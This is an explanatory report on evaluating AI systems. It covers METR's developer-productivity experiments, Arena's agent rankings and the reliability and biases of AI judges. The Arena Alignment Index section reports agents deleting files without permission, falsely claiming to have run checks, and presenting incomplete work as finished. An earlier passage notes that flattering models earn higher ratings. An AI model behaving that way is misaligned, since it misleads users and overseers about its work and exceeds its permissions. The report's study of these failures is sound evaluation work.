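Some mistaken reactions have causes other than flattery. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR tested whether skilled programmers could tell if AI was helping them. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

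The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that took 143 minutes with AI would have taken about 120 without it, but a developer who believed AI had saved 20% would have guessed 179.

These developers were good judges of code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. That may have felt like less work even though it took longer. Most kept using Cursor after the experiment, so usage figures would also have made it look like a success.

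They may have had good reasons to continue. A programmer might sensibly accept working more slowly if the work is less tiring, but an employer who bought the tool to save time needs to know whether it did.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, reported that the results were unreliable. Developers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

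Selection was the main problem. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimates. METR also thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

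The 19% slowdown may not hold for current tools. But the first experiment shows that experts can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, and newer tools don't make it easier for a developer to know how long a task would have taken without them.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents based on what users do and say while using them for their own work. Users give tasks to one agent at a time, which can search the web, write files and run commands. The site picks the agent's main model at random. In one week users set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

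Arena first measured five signals in each session. Bash, in the fourth, is a program for giving a computer typed commands.

| Original signal | What counted in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve" |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user praised the work in more messages than they complained about it |
| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
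| Bash recovery | After a mistake of its own, the agent soon ran a command that worked |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that didn't exist |

The first three depend on the user, while the other two depend on the record of the agent's commands.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions turn out when they get a particular model. It calls the method causal tracing, and designed it to measure several parts of an agent separately, such as the main model, the instructions and the tools. So far only the main model varies. If Y_m is the average outcome for sessions that got model m, and there are K models, the estimate amounts to

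effect of m = Y_m − (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_K) / K.

Arena also adjusts for how often it assigned each model and gives more weight to recent sessions. The overall score is the average of the effects on the separate signals.

Suppose users approve 70% of tasks with model A, 62% with B and 54% with C. Each model's score is its approval rate minus the average of 62%, so A scores +8, B scores 0 and C scores −8. If a fourth model with 78% approval is added, the average rises to 66% and A's score falls to +4. A model's score therefore depends on the other models in the comparison, and it can fall without the model getting worse.

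Arena (2026) published a ranking on 13 August that covered 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5 scored +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored +10.86%. Each score averages several different kinds of signal, so Opus's score doesn't mean that people finish 12% more tasks with it. The 1.3-point gap could come from more approvals, more praise or fewer failed commands.

### What random assignment can and can't fix

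When people choose their own model, they may give an expensive one their hardest work and use a cheap one for simple questions. The expensive model could then get more complaints even if it is better. Random assignment removes this problem because, with enough sessions, every model gets about the same mix of people and tasks. Arena also hides the model's name, so the model's reputation can't influence the user. The name stays hidden even after the user gives feedback (Arena, 2026, *How to use Agent Mode on Arena*). Agent Arena's data is better on this point than a developer's ordinary usage figures.

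Arena's random assignment has one small gap, because its system may switch to another model partway through a session if a reply seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If Arena still counts the session for the first model, that model gets credit for its replacement's work, but leaving the session out removes some of the first model's worst failures from its score.

Random assignment also can't show that users' approval means good work. If one model gets more approval because it flatters people, the experiment will correctly estimate the extra approval. Cheng and colleagues also assigned their chatbots at random, and the flattering one got better ratings.

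Even when users are assigned to models at random, a signal that counts only some sessions can mislead, because the model can influence which sessions are counted. Suppose models A and B each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks, and half of the users whose tasks succeed click "approve". Half of the users whose tasks fail with A click "disapprove", so A gets 35 approvals and 15 disapprovals, an approval rate of 70%. B's failures are harder to notice, so only 5 users disapprove, and its approval rate is 87.5%.

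Arena's original steerability signal had a fault of this kind, because it counted only the turns after a user had corrected the agent. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 tasks right at first and fixes 5 of the other 10 after a correction. Model B gets 60 right at first and fixes 32 of the other 40. B's steerability is 80% and A's is 50%, although A completes 95 tasks and B completes 92. A's failures may also be on the hardest tasks, which would make them harder to fix.

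On 30 September 2026, Arena acknowledged that the newest models need fewer corrections and had received no credit for it. The signal now covers every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more against a model than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

Bash recovery had the same flaw, since a model that never made a mistake got no credit. It also counted any working command after an error as a recovery, even one unrelated to the original problem. Many models' positions changed when Arena replaced it on 12 October with "bash reliability", the number of failures per command. An AI judge now decides which commands failed through the agent's own fault, because Arena's earlier, simple rules sometimes counted an empty search as a failure and missed errors that other commands had hidden.

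### The revision of 18 November 2026

Arena revised the ranking again on 18 November and renamed it the Agent Arena Index. Confirmed success became "task completion", and tool hallucination no longer counts. Arena had said at launch that it would retire signals that lost relevance. The four remaining signals have equal weight. Arena's help page still describes bash reliability in one place as the number of retries after an error, a method it abandoned in October.

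Users' reactions therefore now account for 75% of the score (three of four signals), up from 60% originally (three of five). The record of commands, which is less vulnerable to flattery, accounts for only 25%.

Different signals can also put different models first. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 was first overall with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334, scores so close that the order may be due to chance. Fable's overall lead must come mostly from the other signals, such as praise or fewer failed commands.

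Someone who only wants the job finished might look at task completion first, then at time and cost. The median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11 with Fable, compared with about 26 minutes and $8.60 with Opus.

### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena examined its sessions and found that agents usually attempt every part of a request, and that their most common shortfall is leaving one part incomplete. Less often, an agent presents incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". Users who believe the bluff will click "approve", which raises the model's score for task completion.

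The Arena Alignment Index, which the company launched on 8 October 2026, counts failures of this sort. It compares 27 models across about 90,000 real sessions and covers three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something beyond the user's request or permission, such as deleting files.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
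- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

Arena says that newer models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. Even these models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

An evaluator can look for false claims and unauthorised actions without relying on the user's opinion. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but the log contains no test command, the report is false even if the user was pleased. Unauthorised actions are harder to judge because instructions can be ambiguous. A user who asks an agent to "clean up this folder" may or may not want it to delete old drafts.

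The quality of the index depends on who or what applies these definitions. Arena's help page gives the definitions, but not who labels the sessions or how often people agree with the labels. Arena probably had a model label most of the 90,000 sessions. Without a comparison with human labels, a difference between two models on the index could partly reflect how easily the grader detects each one's failures.

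The sample is also too small to compare models on rare failures. It averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times for each model.

### When a reaction is good evidence

A user's reaction is most informative when the user can check the result, would suffer if it was wrong, and is counted whether or not they choose to give feedback. A programmer who asks an agent to stop a program from crashing can run it again. If it still crashes, she still has a problem and will probably say so. If the company records in every such session whether the program ran, it doesn't have to rely on the few users who click a feedback button.

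When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, a high rating shows little more than that the user was pleased. The user can't check the advice and enjoys being told they are right, and much of the harm from bad advice may fall on the other person.

Users also have to be able to check what the evaluator wants to measure. The developers in METR's study could test their code and lost their own time when AI slowed them down, so their opinion of the code was useful. But they wrongly thought AI had saved them time, because they had nothing to compare their working time with.

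Developers can get better evidence by waiting. They could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the answer turned out to be right, or check whether a programmer has kept the agent's code after a month. Waiting gives users time to discover mistakes, though fewer will respond, and some will never learn that the answer was wrong. For medical or legal advice, an expert would still have to check a sample of the answers.

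Complaints are often better evidence than praise. A user who reports a dead link or a wrong total has usually checked something, and the developer can check it too. Praise such as "looks great" may come from a user who hasn't noticed a mistake yet.

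## How does a model grade another model, and how often does it agree with people?

Developers leave most grading to AI judges, whose verdicts are useful only if they match what a careful person would have decided.

### Five ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chat assistant whether she can return shoes she has worn once. The shop accepts returns only of unworn shoes within 30 days. The assistant wrongly replies, "Yes, you can return them within 30 days". The table shows how five kinds of AI judge might grade that reply.

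| Form | What the judge gets besides the question and the reply | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | "Rate this reply from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness." | "8. Clear and direct." |
| Pairwise choice | A second reply ("I'm not sure, please ask the shop") and the instruction "Which reply is better, A or B, or is it a tie?" | "A" |
| Rubric | "Answer yes or no. Does the reply give the deadline? Does it say the shoes must be unworn? Is it polite?" | "Yes, no, yes" |
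| Reference answer | "Correct answer: No, the shop accepts only unworn shoes. Does the reply agree?" | "No" |
| Reward model | Nothing | 0.71 |

The single-score and pairwise judges accept the wrong answer because they don't have the shop's policy. The judges with a rubric or a reference answer can catch the mistake, but only because someone who knew the policy included it there.

A reference answer can help a judge model even when the model could solve the problem alone. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When told to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in 6, often by copying a mistake from the answers. When it solved each problem without seeing the answers and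 was then given its solution as a reference, it failed in 3.

Pairwise choices pick up small differences better than single scores do, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 pairings, while scoring them separately takes 20 sets of scores. However, single scores can shift when the developer replaces the judge with a newer model.

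Rubrics are common in medicine, where an accurate answer can still be incomplete or unsafe. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges on medical tasks. Nearly all gave the judge a written prompt, often with separate criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. Anyone can read such a prompt and change its criteria. A reward model has no written criteria, so developers have to retrain it to change what it rewards.

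### Where the comparison with people comes from

Zheng and colleagues first claimed that AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs.

| First question of each pair | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
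|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both named a winner | 85% | 81% |
| Agreement with ties included | 66% | 63% |

The 85% figure that people usually remember excludes the 36% of comparisons between GPT-4 and a person in which at least one of them called a tie. The researchers also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers, so the figure excludes those cases too.

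Many of the remaining comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when two models were far apart in quality, but about 70% of the time when the models were close, as they are in most choices buyers make today. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't require unusual ability. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's favourite 90% of the time. Two people then agree in

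0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, while a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with any one of them 90% of the time. A judge therefore passes this test most easily when people are inconsistent.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The experiment can't show whether the explanations pointed out things people had missed or were only persuasive.

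### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

Suppose people consider 90% of a support assistant's answers good. A judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time, although it has found none of the bad answers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same proportions of "good" and "bad" but handed them out at random. The judge that passes everything has p_o = 0.9 and

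p_e = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9,

so its kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Researchers often call values from 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, but these labels are only conventions.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate kappa for a real AI judge. The judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect by comparing them with official answers.

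| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge accepted 62.1% and people accepted 72.0%, so chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, and

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

Two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. The judge was good but clearly not as good as a second person.

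In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, because the answer was right but incomplete. Relying on the judge alone would have meant reporting that GPT-4o got 62% of the questions right instead of 72%. A developer can't see this from the 88.3% or the kappa, and so needs all four numbers in the table.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. It used MT-Bench for people's preferences, JudgeBench for pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench for pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for five of the judges.

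| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so its MT-Bench result would have been a poor reason to choose it for grading maths.

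On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched people's verdicts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. If "A", "B" and "tie" are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, well above the reported range.

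Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.51 means the judge and people agree on about 67% of all pairs. Zheng and colleagues found almost exactly the same rate for GPT-4 with ties included.

People would get about the same kappas as the judges. On MT-Bench, they agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first questions and 67% on the follow-ups, which on the same assumption corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5. The judges' kappas are therefore low mostly because people disagree about these answers, which a better judge can't change. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa hardly changed on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench, where a right answer exists, it rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61.

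Seven of the judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, normally reason before answering. The researchers switched this off to keep the judges comparable, so the results may underestimate these models on hard problems.

### Asking the same judge again

Part of the disagreement between a model judge and people arises because the judge's verdicts vary when it compares the same answers repeatedly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a pair matched its most common verdict on that pair.

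Two runs are less likely to match each other than one run is to match the usual verdict, because either run can differ from it. The study's figures imply that two runs would disagree about one time in five. On the 14 stable questions, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the usual one, compared with 23.6% on the other 15.

The two judges' usual verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. With so few questions, the true agreement rate could be from about 58% to 88%. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases.

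These results probably exaggerate how unstable judges are in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, and the judges' average scores for them were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Both judges are small, older models from one company. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of the reversals came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

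Developers can make a judge more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. At a temperature of zero, the share of unusual verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Developers can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. On average, eleven runs were enough to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

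Neither remedy makes a judge's most frequent verdict correct. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29, the third lowest.

### Which tasks do judges grade well?

AI judges do best when the criterion is specific and they are given the evidence. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges graded the memorisation, validity and structure of each attempt by a model to find a scientific law. Their agreement (kappa) with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 respectively. All three were within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, although the one for validity was at the very bottom.

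On questions about a model's conduct, judges can also agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable dynamics in conversations with AI, repeats the MT-Bench comparison with newer models. Its judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). The human figure comes from 90 comparisons, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 agreed with the same people only 81.1% of the time, so the choice of judge made a larger difference.

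A judge's overall agreement with people can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus, and their majority vote reached 0.74, no better than the best single judge. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" but only 0.34 on "Embellishes".

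*PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse requests from people in distress, shows a similar split. Model judges agreed well with people on whether a reply refused and whether it pointed to outside help. They agreed less on whether it had a sound basis in psychology, which the judge scored higher than both human raters did, by 0.56 and 0.94 points on average. The paper suggests that people graded replies against general psychological theory, while the judge's scores reflected only whether the reply was reasonable given what the user had written.

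Expert opinion is even harder for a model to match. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mixtral families assessed whether passages from a European Court of Human Rights case were enough to explain its outcome. Most of the better results reached a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert. The sample was only 30 documents, and a stronger model might do better.

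For some tasks, people agree with each other too little to provide a standard. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models grade conversations meant to give emotional support. The models' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings, or 0.15 on a measure that allows for tied ratings. The researchers put the limit for human raters at about 0.45. A model could hardly do well by that standard, so a low correlation doesn't show whether it recognises emotional support well.

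### Arena's AutoEval

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks a new model before people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes from its site. The process has four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts from its site, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. If the new model's answer scores 0.4 higher, for example, its share of the vote is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%.
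4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates scores in its usual way.

An automated ranking takes less than an hour, whereas collecting human votes takes days. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The test is fair because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on those models. The rank correlation between AutoEval's scores and people's votes was above 0.98. Arena also says its text reward model predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, but it doesn't give the accuracy itself.

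AutoEval is weaker at separating close models. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can detect fairly small differences. But neighbours on Arena's ranking are often less than 10 points apart, and Arena says models within 5 points of each other are indistinguishable even with human votes. A correlation of 0.98 across more than 40 models is also weak evidence that the top three are in the right order.

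All these figures come from Arena, which has an interest in showing that its method works. The comparison measures only how well AutoEval predicts voters, so the experimental Maverick would probably have done well. Arena acknowledges that voters' preferences change, so it has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

### How poor verdicts can produce a good ranking

AutoEval's correlation can be high even if many of its single votes are wrong. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and a judge reverses 30% of people's verdicts at random. A's share of the judge's verdicts is

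0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52%.

A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 5 points to 2. With n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which falls to 2 points at about 2,400 comparisons. Without the random errors, about 385 would have been enough.

Even with 2,400 comparisons, the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time, because chance can also push the result towards 50%. About 4,900 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a lot of work for people, but Claude Opus 4.6 could read them for about $49 at its April 2026 price, if each pair were 2,000 tokens long.

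An AI judge can disagree with people on many individual votes and still rank models much as they do. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with 16,038 Arena votes on 20 models. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of the votes that named a winner, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 and the voters chose the same winner in 2,298 of the 3,400 cases where both named one, or 68%. GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of all cases, so it often named a winner where people saw no clear difference.

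A judge that ranks models well isn't necessarily good for training one. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of a small Llama model, then let Arena's visitors vote on the results. How well a reward model ranked the 20 existing models barely predicted how good the trained model would be. The best predictor was the reward model's accuracy on single votes. This makes sense because training uses each verdict to change the model, so errors can affect it even if they would cancel out in a ranking.

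Averaging also removes only random error. Suppose the judge likes B's style, so it reverses 30% of the verdicts that A deserves to win but only 10% of those that B deserves to win. A's share is then

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 43%,

and A, the better model, appears to lose. More comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Running the same judge again doesn't help with this either. Huang and colleagues found that verdicts differed about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. A developer who averages ten runs of one judge may therefore get a very stable score that differs from another judge's, and needs human labels to find out which is right.

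## Which mistakes do AI judges make systematically?

Evaluators look for biases that averaging doesn't remove by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the name of their author, and checking whether the verdicts change.

### The order of the answers

A model judge comparing two answers reads them one after the other in a single text. Their order should not affect which one it prefers. The standard test is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time.

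Norman and colleagues ran this test on all 21 of their judges, using MT-Bench answers. Every answer appeared once in each position, so an unbiased judge that never called a tie would choose the first answer in 50% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B 19.2.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, but repeating a comparison reveals only random variation. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. A developer who repeats a comparison 50 times without changing the order gets the same verdict 50 times, so the judge looks perfectly reliable until the developer swaps the answers, which reverses every verdict.

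How far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50% is an imperfect measure of position bias. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 5.7 points away. If it never called a tie, swapping the answers would have to change at least 11.4% of its verdicts to produce that figure, but Norman and colleagues report that only 7.7% changed. Ties could explain the mismatch, because a judge that often calls a tie chooses the first answer less than half the time even if it ignores the order.

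The share of verdicts that change after a swap is easier to interpret. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts far less often (a correlation of −0.96). Position probably decides the verdict when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

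Developers can count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers are swapped, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost but stops either answer from gaining by its position. It doesn't show which answer was better in the tied cases. With GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, more than a third of the comparisons would end without a winner.

### Length and style

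Longer answers may also be more useful, so the cleanest way to test for length bias is to add words without adding content. Yang and colleagues did this by padding answers with a harmless, generic passage. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether length still affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answers' length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising US doctors. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, out of eight. In simulated consultations with patients, they ranked between 1.7 and 3 places higher.

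Neither result comes from comparing answers with the same content at different lengths. Completeness was one of the medical study's five criteria, so some of the longer answers probably deserved their rank. There could also be a bias toward length despite the near-zero correlations if the longer answers in that set happened to be slightly worse. Padding an answer, which adds length but no content, avoids both problems.

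Length bias also depends on the judge. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three judges showed a bias towards length, while a fourth, Skywork, did not. Such differences may not show up in a judge's overall agreement with people. In an earlier medical experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, researchers paired long answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave those answers high scores.

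### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also put Opus first overall.

Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the self-preference is two places. The judges didn't see who had written the answers, and they saw them in random order.

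All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Letting models rank their own answers changed the results. With all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth. If no model ranks its own answers, Sol's average rank is about 4.67 and Sonnet's is 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead.

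Random ranking could explain the smallest effects. The other judges put Qwen 3.8 27B's answers last, and if Qwen ranked answers partly at random, it would move its own up towards the middle. Random ranking can't explain Sol's result, because the other judges already placed Sol's answers near the middle.

The study can't show whose rankings were right, because the researchers hadn't finished comparing them with doctors' judgements. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so it could favour its own answers without recognising them. Earlier work cited by Ansari and colleagues found that judges prefer text with low perplexity, which is text they can easily predict word by word, as they usually can with their own writing.

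A judge can also seem to favour its own answers because a question is too hard for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a judge compared its own worse answer with a better one from another model. Having already failed the question, the judge may be guessing when it picks its own answer. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the judge's answer replaced by an equally poor one from a third model. They counted as self-preference only the difference between how often the judge chose its own answer and how often it chose the replacement.

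On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 35.3%. This was 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' worse answers, so more than four fifths of the apparent bias did not depend on who wrote the answers. Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to choose its own worse answers than other models'. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this comparison as a control, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but its abstract gives the same number a different meaning, so the exact share is unclear.

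*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether. Ten models received the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and each chose 20 that would make a good story. The models did this 30 times each, then scored all 300 selections on seven-point scales without knowing which model had made them.

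Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some of those selections were better. Kimi K2.6 rated its own highly, for example, and so did nearly every other judge. The researchers accounted for differences in the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18, but a further analysis of all ten, which let the effect differ between judges, found no significant self-preference.

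The selections still differed by model. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. So a model's typical choices weren't enough to make it favour its own work. In the medical study, where the models wrote full answers, the preference was clear. Style is a likely cause of the difference, although choosing story ingredients also differs from answering doctors' questions in other ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three outside models, and also found that the style of the answers and the judge's training data both affected it.

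### Labels in the prompt

Chae and colleagues then showed the judges selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to the selections labelled as their own, whoever had made them. The difference was about 0.4 points out of seven.

In the medical study, by contrast, adding the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may not recognise its own product name, whereas the label "your own selection" explicitly identifies the answer as its own. A name's reputation can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment with three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Developers can avoid all of these effects by removing labels that identify the author before grading.

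Removing a label isn't always possible, because sometimes the judge's task is to check another system's decision. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film. The judge saw both entries and the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored how well the evidence justified that decision. The study examined whether the decision acted as an anchor, meaning that the judge tended to accept it instead of checking the evidence.

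Reversing the decision while keeping the evidence the same moved scores by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. Large changes are expected even from a good judge, because reversing a correct decision makes it wrong.

The direction of the change is more informative, because a judge that anchors on the label will rate a match as more likely whenever the label is "match". The scores usually showed no such tendency with the more detailed of two prompts. The clearest sign of anchoring came with the shorter prompt, in one dataset where the entries had nearly identical names and 70% to 80% of scores moved towards the new label. Ravideshik and Kejriwal warn that the large shifts don't prove bias.

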